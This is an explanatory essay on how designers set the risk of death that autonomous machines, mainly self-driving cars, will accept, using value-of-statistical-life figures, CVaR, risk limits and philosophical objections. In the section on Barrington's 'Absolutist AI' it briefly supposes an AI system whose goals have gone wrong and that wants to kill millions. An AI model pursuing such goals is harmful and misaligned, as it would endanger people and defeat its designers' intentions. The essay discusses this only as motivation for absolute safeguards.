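# Setting risk aversion for machines whose decisions carry small chances of death

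## What it means to set a machine's aversion to risking a life

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and some software agents regularly choose between options that each carry a very small chance of killing someone. Their designers decide beforehand how large a chance a machine will accept to save time or money or to meet another goal. People usually call this setting the machine's risk aversion, although the phrase has several meanings.

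A self-driving car has stopped at a red light on a road that looks empty. Waiting delays its passenger by a minute. Going avoids the delay but carries a tiny chance that the sensors have missed a cyclist, who would die. (Going is also illegal, but this example ignores that.) A human driver can decide on the spot, but a programmer has to decide for the machine in advance, a point that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) makes about crashes. The same paper argues that a vehicle cannot really evaluate risk until someone puts death, injury and property damage on a common scale, however uncomfortable that is.

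### The accepted probability

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls choosing the option with the highest expected utility the orthodox theory of rational choice under risk. Thoma also says that designers of artificial agents eventually aim to implement this theory.

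At the light, let *c* be the cost of waiting, *D* the death cost (the weight the machine gives to one death, in the same units as *c*) and *p* the chance that going kills someone. Then:

- expected utility of waiting = −*c*
- expected utility of going = *p* × (−*D*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −*pD*

Going is better when *pD* is less than *c*, or when *p* is less than *c*/*D*. The car's accepted probability, the highest chance of a death at which it still goes, is therefore **the cost of waiting divided by the death cost**. If waiting is also dangerous, for example because of a possible collision from behind, *p* is the extra chance of a death that going adds.

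American officials already publish both inputs for other purposes. A table from Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists the federal value of personal travel time as $21.80 per person-hour in 2024 dollars, or about 36 cents a minute. One candidate for the death cost is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what a population pays for many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. Dividing 36 cents by $13.7 million gives an accepted probability of death of about 2.7 in 100 million, or 1 in 38 million, for each minute saved.

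Both inputs have risen over the past decade, but their ratio has barely changed. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) used $13.30 an hour and $9.4 million, which work out at 2.4 in 100 million. Goodall also warns against using a VSL where somebody's death is fairly certain, because governments use it to prioritise safety improvements against anticipated deaths. The red light involves the kind of tiny risk that a VSL is meant for.

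The accepted probability depends heavily on the details of the wait. A second passenger doubles it, and a five-minute light multiplies it by five. An empty robotaxi has almost no reason to go unless a customer is waiting down the road, because it has no passenger whose time it could save.

### Numbers that nobody wrote down

Goodall reproduces a table of penalties from a Google patent. In the patent, a car is behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal, and the software must decide whether to move into the left lane for a better view. The software calculates the penalty for each bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the information from the camera's current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1. The table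 therefore implies that the certain loss of that camera view is exactly as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Interfering with a planned right turn carries a penalty of 50, more than seven times the four collision risks combined. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, but any real table would contain exchange rates of the same kind.

Software with no table still has an accepted probability. If we run the red-light choice repeatedly while raising the chance of a death, the car goes when the chance is zero and waits when death is certain. As long as more danger never makes going more attractive, the car switches at some probability in between, which is its accepted probability. Dividing the weight given to the lost minute by that probability gives the weight that the car's behaviour implies for a death. This also works for a trained neural network, since expected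 utility theory, as Thoma notes, covers any agent whose choices in fact maximise expected utility, whatever procedure produces them.

Decision theorists measure human utilities in much the same way. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) describes the method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose you like A best, C least and B in between, and you are indifferent between B and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C. Then B sits three quarters of the way up your scale from C to A. At the light, A is going safely, B is waiting and C is killing someone. If the car's accepted probability is 2.7 in 100 million, waiting sits almost at the top of its scale.

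A flat rule against going on red is the extreme case, where the accepted probability of a death at that light is zero. The same car still accepts a probability above zero when it drives through green lights. These accepted probabilities may also be inconsistent across situations. A machine may have a different switching point at every junction, with no single death cost that explains them all.

It is also hard to infer a machine's death cost from its behaviour without knowing how much danger it estimated. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the driver-assistance software on about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes in which a car entered a junction against a red light, four of them with injuries. In at least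 some of the incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely before going. Although this resembles the choice in the example, NHTSA does not suggest that the software traded time against danger. Some complaints allege that it failed to detect the state of the signal correctly, and a car that classifies a red light as green will go however high its death cost is.

### Three settings with one name

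People sometimes use "risk aversion" to mean how high the death cost is. If the death cost is ten times higher, the car at the light accepts only a tenth of the probability of a death. But a car with a very high death cost can still be risk neutral, meaning that it ranks options by expected value alone.

Pure risk aversion is a preference for an option with less spread-out outcomes, even if its expected value is lower, when every unit of value counts the same. Thoma first describes someone who takes a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. This may be because the second and third hundred pounds are worth less to the person than the first. That explanation doesn't apply to lives if each life counts equally. Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The certain rescue saves half a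 life fewer on average, and she thinks many people would choose it without being irrational or immoral.

At some probabilities, a purely risk-averse car waits at the light even though going has the better expected value. One way to build such a car is to rank options by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in, say, the worst tenth of cases. All the danger of going falls within that tenth and counts ten times as much, so the highest probability the car accepts drops to a tenth of *c*/*D*.

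A risk limit is a fixed ceiling on the probability of harm that applies however large the benefit of exceeding it. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) discusses the usual version in robotics, the chance constraint, which caps the probability that a cost exceeds some threshold. With a ceiling of one in a billion, the car waits at a light whenever the risk of proceeding is higher than that, even if it has to wait an hour.

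The table applies each setting to a one-minute and a one-hour wait, using the federal figures for 2024. The entries are accepted probabilities, in chances per billion.

| Setting | One-minute wait | One-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Death cost of $13.7 million, risk neutral | 27 | 1,600 |
| Death cost ten times higher, risk neutral | 2.7 | 160 |
| Death cost of $13.7 million, CVaR over the worst tenth of cases | 2.7 | 160 |
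| Death cost of $13.7 million, with a risk limit of one in a billion | 1 | 1 |

The higher death cost and the CVaR rule lead to the same choices at red lights, so watching the car there would not tell you which one its designers used. Their choices can differ when the number of possible deaths varies. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected deaths are 0.003 and 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes whatever the death cost, because the death cost multiplies both figures. A CVaR rule that considers only the worst one case in a thousand counts one death for staying and two for changing lanes, so the car stays in its lane.

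Human choices are ambiguous in the same way. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to stop at a light that might turn red, with a $500 ticket for running it. More people preferred to stop than to accelerate, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and accelerating was the better bet. In the researchers' model, this is because people overestimate both the probability of a red light and the cost of running it, but a plain dislike of gambling could produce the same choice.

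There is a long-running argument over whether expected utility theory can distinguish someone's attitude to risk itself from how much they value more of a good. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story about a professional gambler who refuses to swap his only copy of a beloved book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk averse, but the gambler replies that he has no problem with risk and that a second and third copy are nearly worthless to him. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that the orthodox treatment conflates the two attitudes. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, answer that the theory never tied them together. They argue that how much someone values extra money and their attitude to "pure risk" are independent inputs into their overall attitude to risk.

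In practice, somebody has to specify what the death cost includes. If it measures only how bad a death is, maximising expected utility makes the machine risk neutral. Thoma finds that the standard approach to building artificial agents makes them risk neutral in this way, and that people in the field don't often acknowledge it. If the death cost already includes some aversion to risk, adding CVaR counts that aversion twice.

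Designers often confuse these settings. Majumdar and Pavone describe how designers reshape a robot's costs to make it more sensitive to bad outcomes, and say this can quickly become "cost function hacking" and lead the robot to behave irrationally. The usual alternative is to plan for the worst case, but they point out that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

### Per decision, per mile, per hour, per year

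The accepted probability at the light is a risk per decision. Road statistics are normally per mile, engineering targets are often per hour, and limits that protect the public are per person per year. Figures for the same danger can differ by factors of thousands depending on the unit.

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes on US roads, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) found that American drivers averaged 31.1 miles and 60.4 minutes behind the wheel each day in 2024, which is about 31 miles an hour. At that speed, the death rate is roughly 3.7 per 10 million hours of driving. The year's deaths also come to about 11.5 per 100,000 residents. The rate per mile is falling, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*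 (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles.

The red-light figure, a 2.7 in 100 million chance of death, is about the risk carried by 2.2 miles of average American driving, or a little over four minutes on the road. A car that took ten such chances an hour, each at exactly the accepted probability, would add about 70% to the average hourly death rate. A million cars that each took one such chance a day would kill about ten people a year and save about six million hours. Converting a per-decision risk into any of the other units requires knowing how often the decision comes up.

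### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is one person's chance of being killed, usually over a year. Suppose a thousand cars a day go through the same red light, each with the accepted probability of killing someone, and the expected toll is about one death a century. If the only person who ever crosses there is a night watchman, his individual risk is about 1 in 100 a year. If a thousand people use the crossing equally often, the expected toll is the same, but each person's risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

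Goodall gives a less contrived example from another patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway shifts away from a large truck and towards a small car. This probably lowers the total harm from crashes, but it also moves risk onto people in small cars without asking them.

Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill given numbers of people. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*, a course page, compares a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing one person with a 1 in a million risk of killing a group of 1,000. Both lead to the same number of deaths in the long run, but people usually find the group risk less acceptable because many deaths at once are more newsworthy and cause more concern. Regulators and engineers often build this attitude into their curves and risk matrices (tables that sort hazards by frequency and severity), so the acceptable frequency falls as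 the number of possible deaths rises.

Designers also confuse units, and the resulting errors can be very large. Britain's published limits on individual risk, for instance, cover all the hazards a person faces from an activity together, so an engineer who applies one to a single hazard allows that hazard as much risk as the limit permits for all of them combined. Copying a yearly limit into software as a limit on each decision is worse. If the limit is one in a million, a pedestrian exposed to a thousand such decisions a year could face a yearly risk of one in a thousand, even though every decision is within the limit.

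## Theory: giving a death a finite cost

The accepted probability at the red light is the cost of waiting divided by the death cost, which only works if the death cost is finite. Many people find a finite cost offensive and would rather make it infinite or give the machine an absolute rule against killing. Philosophers have examined these alternatives in some detail. The crude versions either prevent the machine from acting or let it take far too much risk, and the most careful version still needs a finite death cost.

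### The continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's choices between gambles fit expected utility theory exactly when its preferences obey four axioms. Three of them are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity (if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A), and independence (mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one it prefers).

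The fourth axiom, continuity, makes the death cost finite. Given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, continuity requires that there be some probability of the worst at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the other two. At the light, the car is therefore indifferent between going and waiting at some nonzero chance of a death. That chance is the accepted probability, *c*/*D*, which is above zero only if *D* is finite.

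The continuity axiom sets no upper limit on *D*. A car with a death cost of a trillion dollars satisfies the axiom, and it accepts a chance of death of about 4 in 10 trillion to avoid a minute's delay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many people think they would not accept any chance of dying for $10, although the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks they never trade life against money, but it only shows what people do. Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that refusing such gambles could still be rational, and that people crossing the street may not be thinking about death at all.

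A better argument for continuity uses small steps. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, a series of outcomes in which yearly income falls from over a million dollars to zero, one dollar at a time. A large enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for a small risk of losing one. Yet many people feel that no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of ending up with nothing. Stefánsson shows that these two judgements contradict each other if, for any chance of one outcome, there is a smaller chance of a slightly worse outcome that is equally acceptable. The proof also requires indifference to be transitive, but it doesn't use the independence axiom, which Stefánsson rejects on other grounds.

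A similar series of steps leads from a scratched bumper to a death. Suppose the car will take a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scratch to save a minute. Then it should take some smaller chance of a dent to save the same minute, a still smaller chance of a bruised cyclist, and so on through broken bones to a fatal injury. The probability shrinks at every step but never reaches zero. Anyone who thinks no chance of death is worth a minute has to say at which step a smaller probability stops making up for a slightly worse outcome.

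Stefánsson does find a consistent way to limit the trade-offs. They can hold everywhere except on the last steps into a set of catastrophic outcomes, and the agent can then accept a chance of catastrophe only when the possible gain is large. A car built like this would risk a death to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, but never to save a minute. But most gains in driving are small. Going at 30 miles an hour rather than 29 saves a few seconds and adds a little danger, so this car could never choose the higher speed.

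### Infinite costs and absolute priority for life

If a death has infinite cost, any option with a chance of a death has an infinite expected cost, because infinity multiplied by one in a billion is still infinity. Going through the red light is then infinitely bad, and so is waiting, since the car behind might fail to stop.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, makes the same point about an infinite reward. Pascal argued that the chance of an infinitely good afterlife makes believing in God the best bet. Hájek replies that tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads has the same infinite expectation, and so does going for a beer, since a beer drinker might end up believing too. Every act then has the same expected value, which makes practical reasoning useless. The same problem occurs in computers, because in standard floating-point arithmetic an infinite penalty times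 any positive probability is infinite. A planner would therefore assign the same expected penalty to a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone as to a 1 in 10 billion chance.

Hájek discusses two ways to break the ties. One is to choose, among options with equal expectations, the one with the highest chance of the infinite reward, which for a car means the lowest chance of a death. The other is to use the surreal numbers, a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes, in which half of an infinite reward is worth less than the whole. Both methods let the car rank its options again, but any reduction in the chance of a death, however small, now outweighs any amount of time saved, which gives life absolute priority.

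A car with that priority would hardly ever move. Time counts only when two options carry exactly the same chance of a death, and they almost never do. At the average American death rate, a three-mile trip to the shops carries a chance of a death of about 3.6 in 100 million, so the car would not go unless staying at home was more dangerous. It would make trips that lowered the total chance of a death, which could include ambulance runs and rides for people who would otherwise go by motorcycle. But if traffic were slightly safer at three in the morning, the car would make its passengers wait until then.

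### Ignoring small probabilities

One possible fix is to keep the absolute rule but treat any probability of death below some cut-off as zero. The car can then drive, because most manoeuvres fall below the cut-off.

The ignored chances add up. With a cut-off of one in a million, a million cars that each took one chance a day just under it would kill about one person a day, compared with ten a year using the federal values for time and life. The cut-off also removes any reason to weigh what the car gains, so the car would take such a chance to save a second. A lower cut-off helps, but it makes the answer depend on where one decision ends and the next begins. At one in a billion, the rule forbids the trip to the shops if the whole trip is one decision, but allows it if each hundred yards is a separate decision.

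The answer also depends on how finely the software divides up what could go wrong. A 1.8 in a million chance of hitting a cyclist is above the one-in-a-million cut-off. But if the software lists cyclists coming from the left and from the right separately, at 0.9 in a million each, both risks fall below the cut-off and are ignored. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls this problem partition sensitivity and lists it among the objections to ignoring improbable outcomes.

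Some philosophers defend thresholds against the charge that risks add up. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, consider acting against two people who are each very probably not innocent. Each person's chance of being innocent may fall below the permitted threshold while the chance that at least one is innocent exceeds it. They answer that moral constraints protect individual people, so the threshold should apply to each person separately. This answer may work for a fleet that spreads tiny risks over millions of strangers. But it fails for someone who uses the same crossing every night, because that person's own risk builds up, and it doesn't change how many people die.

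### Rounding expected harm

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), which is mainly about preventing catastrophes, proposes a more careful absolute rule. If an AI system wants to kill millions of innocent people, it may have correctly worked out that its designers would want this, but it is far more likely that its goals have gone wrong. An absolute ban is therefore a good safeguard even for people who don't believe in absolute moral rules.

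The ban must also cover acts that only risk killing. Barrington gives each act an expected duty violation, which grows with the probability and number of killings. The agent rounds this figure to the nearest multiple of some unit *n* and chooses the act with the smallest rounded violation. If acts tie, it picks the one with the highest unrounded expected value.

Suppose *n* is one expected killing in a million, so anything below half of that rounds to zero. Going through the red light, at 2.7 in 100 million, then ties with waiting, and expected value decides between them. Barrington says killing should count as bad in this second step too, so the car still needs a death cost. With the federal figures, the rule makes a difference at the light only when going would save about 19 minutes or more. For shorter delays, the death cost rules out going at a lower risk than the ban does.

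Rounding the expected harm avoids a serious fault of cut-offs on probability. A cut-off of one in a million ignores a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one person, and also the same chance of killing a thousand. Under Barrington's rule, the first risk rounds to zero, but the second comes to 100 units, so the ban applies. Barrington's rule also does better when every option is dangerous. For example, a skidding car may have two options that both exceed the limit, one by slightly more. A cut-off rule with absolute priority requires the slightly safer option whatever else is at stake, whereas rounding usually treats the two as equal, so the choice can depend on other considerations.

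However, the theory's verdicts depend mostly on *n*, and Barrington says only that *n* is "contextually determined". Rounding also produces odd jumps. With *n* at one in a million, no benefit can justify raising the risk from 0.49 to 0.51 in a million, but an ordinary benefit can justify raising it from 0.51 to 1.49, which adds almost fifty times as much risk. Barrington accepts such jumps, arguing that an agent without them would just be maximising expected value.

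An agent can also get around the rule by splitting a forbidden act into a series of permitted ones. Barrington suggests in a footnote that the rounding should become finer as an agent uses up risk. A car would then need a running tally of its risk, and somebody would have to decide whether to keep that tally for each trip, each car or the whole fleet. If each car had its own tally, an old car would stop at lights that a new one would drive through, and replacing the car would reset the tally.

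The rule also conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whether or not some event happens, you ought to do it when you don't know whether the event will happen. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. If it is empty, pulling the trigger will only scare her. If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, he ought not to pull, because of his duty not to kill. If he knew it was empty, he ought not to pull either, because frightening Amber would achieve nothing. But if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he ought to pull when he doesn't know.

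Barrington thinks this is acceptable, since uncertainty removes the duty but leaves the possible benefit. Critics also argue that agents who break such principles will follow plans that are certain to leave them worse off, and that advanced AI systems will learn to stop breaking them. Barrington answers that absolutists don't judge acts by outcomes alone. Developers could also train a system by penalizing it for taking too much risk even when things turn out well, or add a second module that vetoes dangerous plans. But as Barrington notes, systems usually learn about risk from how often bad outcomes happen. No developer can let a car learn a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian that way.

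I would not use the catastrophe argument to set a car's behaviour at a red light in any case.

An absolute limit makes sense for acts that would kill millions, which designers almost never want a machine to do. But they constantly want machines to do useful things that carry a tiny risk of killing someone, such as ordinary driving, and for these the machine needs a finite penalty for a death.

### Where a finite number comes from

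In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest scoring the behavior of driving software in money. The usual monetary value for a death is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $137 to remove it. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. The VSL is therefore $13.7 million, or $137 divided by 1/100,000, although nobody in the example has agreed to die for that amount.

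The same figure comes out of expected utility theory. Let *u*(*w*) be the utility of being alive with wealth *w*, let death have a utility of zero, and let *p* be the chance of dying. Expected utility is then (1 − *p*)*u*(*w*). If the risk rises slightly, the extra money that exactly makes up for it, per unit of added risk, is:

VSL = *u*(*w*) / [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*)]

Here *u*′(*w*) is the utility of one more dollar. The numerator is what the person loses by dying, and the denominator converts that loss into dollars. The formula also requires continuity, because without it *u*(*w*) need not be finite on this scale.

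Economists estimate the VSL partly by comparing wages in jobs with different death rates, adjusting for education, experience and other things that affect pay. If workers get an extra $1,370 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied VSL is $13.7 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks and can choose between jobs. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most. Purchases of safety equipment give similar evidence. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as private decisions in which preventing injury and death matters.

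Surveys instead ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. They can cover risks that wages don't reflect, such as those to pedestrians and children. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and people struggle with tiny probabilities. They often offer much the same amount for a reduction ten times as large, which makes the implied VSL about ten times smaller.

Estimates vary a good deal. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the US Department of Transportation set the VSL at $9.1 million and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. It has since raised the central figure every year to account for prices and real incomes, and the figure is now $14.2 million. Choosing a figure is partly political. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the VSL guidance it had issued less than two years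 earlier, citing weak evidence, a mismatch with other federal guidance and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits".

### The red light in money

The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) compares the cost of delays with the cost of deaths in an imaginary road project. Trains at a level crossing delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. If each person's time is worth $21.80 an hour and cars carry 1.52 people on average, the delays cost $403,155 a year. At $13.7 million each, the deaths cost $9.59 million a year, nearly 24 times as much. The two costs would be equal if the crossing killed one person every 34 years.

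The red-light example uses the same two prices, and its result of 2.7 in 100 million looks more precise than it is. The table below uses other federal time values, which Caltrans lists in 2024 dollars, and the low and high VSLs from 2013, scaled up in proportion to the central one. Each entry is the probability of death accepted to avoid a one-minute delay, in chances per 100 million.

| Value of an hour | VSL of $7.8 million | VSL of $13.7 million | VSL of $19.4 million |
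|---|---|---|---|
| $21.80, local personal travel | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| $28.20, personal travel between cities | 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| $37.20, a truck or business vehicle | 7.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| $43.60, waiting for local public transport | 9.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The last row follows federal advice to count waiting time for public transport double, which might suit a customer waiting at the kerb for a robotaxi. The accepted probability varies by a factor of five across the table. This range is wide for a safety setting, but much narrower than the gap between any entry and a cut-off of one in a million. A single minute may also be worth less than a sixtieth as much as an hour, since people can do little with it, and this would lower every entry.

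### Objections to using the VSL

The VSL holds only for small risks. Someone who pays $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept $13.7 million to die for certain, and most people could not pay $6.85 million to avoid a 50% chance. As the risk grows, people run out of money to pay for safety, and the amount they would demand for accepting danger may have no limit. The formula works better, if anything, at the light, where the chance of death is hundreds of times smaller than 1 in 100,000, because the VSL is the rate at which people trade money for very small changes in risk.

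People with higher incomes also pay more for safety. In the formula, more wealth raises *u*(*w*) and usually lowers the value of another dollar, so the VSL rises. A car that estimated each pedestrian's VSL would drive more dangerously in poor neighbourhoods, which almost everyone would find repugnant. The department avoids this by using one value for everybody. Designers would have to use one value for time too. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income, so a car that applied this to its own passenger would take more risks to save time for a banker than for a cleaner.

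Using averages leaves open which figures to use in different countries. A manufacturer that used local figures would give both a death and a minute a lower cost in a poorer country. If both costs were proportional to income, the accepted probability of death would be the same everywhere. A manufacturer that combined a rich country's value of time with a poor country's VSL would get a far more dangerous car.

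The objection that worries me least in theory and most in practice is about consent.

 

The VSL measures how much people will pay to reduce their own risk, or how much they must be paid to accept more of it. A worker in a dangerous job receives a higher wage for the risk, but the cyclist at the red light is put in danger to save the passenger a minute, without being asked or paid. People tend to demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an old one, so a figure based on what people pay for safety may be too low for the cyclist.

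One reply is that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes cyclists or pedestrians. For someone who spent equal time in each role, the minutes saved would make up for the added risk, at a rate they already accept elsewhere in their lives. This reply works reasonably well for a city where nearly everyone uses the cars, but not for children who walk to school or people who can't afford a ride, because they bear the risk and save no time.

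Designers could assign a higher cost to a bystander's death than to a passenger's. But they can't use wage studies to decide how much higher, because those studies include no one in the cyclist's position.

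## Theory: what extra aversion to risk changes when probabilities are tiny

If a machine's designers assign a finite cost to a death, it can maximise expected value, but many engineers think this isn't cautious enough. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, object that minimising expected cost ignores everything about the distribution of costs except its average. Planning for the worst case instead has worked very well in aerospace, but it requires designers to know the limits of what can go wrong, and nobody knows those limits for a cyclist in traffic.

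Several rules lie between these extremes. Exponential disutility gives each additional death more weight than the one before. CVaR averages the loss over only the worst cases, and a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Under all three, losing one life for certain is better than an even chance of losing two. But when the chance of a death is tiny, CVaR and Buchak's rule usually have the same effect as a larger penalty per death.

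### Exponential disutility

The disutility of an outcome is a number for how bad it is. Exponential disutility gives *n* deaths the value

e^(α*n*) − 1

and the machine chooses the option with the lowest expected disutility. The setting α controls the curve. Each further death adds e^α times as much as the one before, so a tiny α makes deaths count almost equally. When α is ln 2 (about 0.69), each death adds twice as much as the last, and one, two and three deaths have disutilities of 1, 3 and 7.

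Control engineers often apply the same curve to a machine's total cost, which adds delays and deaths together. If *Z* is the uncertain cost, they minimise (1/θ) ln E[e^(θ*Z*)], where E means the expected value and a larger θ means more aversion to risk. *Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) lists this among the ways to make learning agents sensitive to risk. The logarithm converts the result back into a sure cost that would be as bad as the gamble, without changing which option is best.

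The exponential curve rises very steeply. With α at ln 2, killing 40 people on a bus is about 1.1 trillion times as bad as killing one person. A car with this setting would run over a pedestrian for certain rather than take a one in a trillion chance of killing all 40. A gentler curve such as *n*^1.6 gives almost the same weight to two deaths (3.03 times one death, compared with 3 on the exponential curve), but it makes 40 deaths only about 366 times as bad as one. A designer who picks α by thinking about one or two deaths therefore also gives extreme weight to bus crashes.

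### CVaR

To calculate CVaR, sort the possible outcomes from worst to best, take the worst fraction *q* of the probability, and average the cost over that part. Majumdar and Pavone define it through another measure, value at risk (VaR). VaR at level *t* is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with a probability of at most *t*, and

CVaR_*q*(*Z*) = (1/*q*) ∫₀^*q* VaR_*t*(*Z*) d*t*

With *q* at 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case.

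VaR itself is dangerous for machines that carry small risks of death. If going through the red light has less than a 5% chance of causing a death, the death lies beyond the 5% level, and VaR at that level is zero. A car that minimised VaR would therefore go. In a similar example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR at the 30% level favours the second option, because 1.99 is less than 2. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for assessing market risk.

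CVaR does include the rare death. If *p* is smaller than *q*, going through the light has a CVaR of *pD*/*q*.

### Buchak's rule

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, keeps the usual utilities and probabilities and adds a risk function, *r*. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as, and adds the possible improvements one at a time. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the chance of getting it. Buchak multiplies it by *r* of that chance:

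REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The outcomes run from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and *P*ᵢ is the chance of getting *x*ᵢ or better. The function *r* rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a benefit with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, so the person is cautious.

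Buchak compares a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 to a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility joins it. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10, so the stable job is clearly better. With *r*(*p*) = √*p*, the start-up is worth 4.88. Buchak argues that people with any of these three attitudes to risk can be rational, because a person's values and beliefs don't settle how much weight to put on the worse possibilities.

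For a car at the light, the worst outcome is a death, with utility −*D*. Nobody dying is better by *D* and has probability 1 − *p*, so the value of going is −*D*[1 − *r*(1 − *p*)]. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the bracket is 2*p* − *p*². When *p* is tiny, *p*² is negligible and the value is about −2*pD*, which is what ordinary expected utility would give if *D* were doubled.

### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone propose general conditions that any measure of a robot's risk should meet, rather than comparing such measures on single cases, which could go on indefinitely. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause, and define the robot's risk as the size of that deposit.

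| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A0. Monetary costs | All costs are in money. | The deposit has a concrete meaning, which may also help with insurance. |
| A1. Monotonicity | If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large. | There is no outcome in which the costlier robot does better. |
| A2. Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost. | The owner can set aside a known amount. |
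| A3. Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, and likewise for any other multiple. | Rescaling the costs is like changing the currency. |
| A4. Subadditivity | Two robots together need no larger a deposit than the sum of their separate ones. | One robot may make up for the other's failure. |
| A5. Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum. | Neither robot offers any protection against the other's failure. |
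| A6. Law invariance | Robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit. | It doesn't matter which events cause which costs. |

A popular risk measure in robotics, the mean cost plus the variance of the cost, violates A1, even though A1 seems obvious. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, and one controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 while another's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller does worse under the first disturbance and the same under the others. But its costs have less variance, so it scores 3.44 against the first controller's 3.75, and a robot minimizing this measure chooses it.

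CVaR satisfies all the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem from finance that the measures satisfying A1 to A6 are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs with different tail fractions. These include expected cost, the worst case and, if utility falls in proportion to cost, Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

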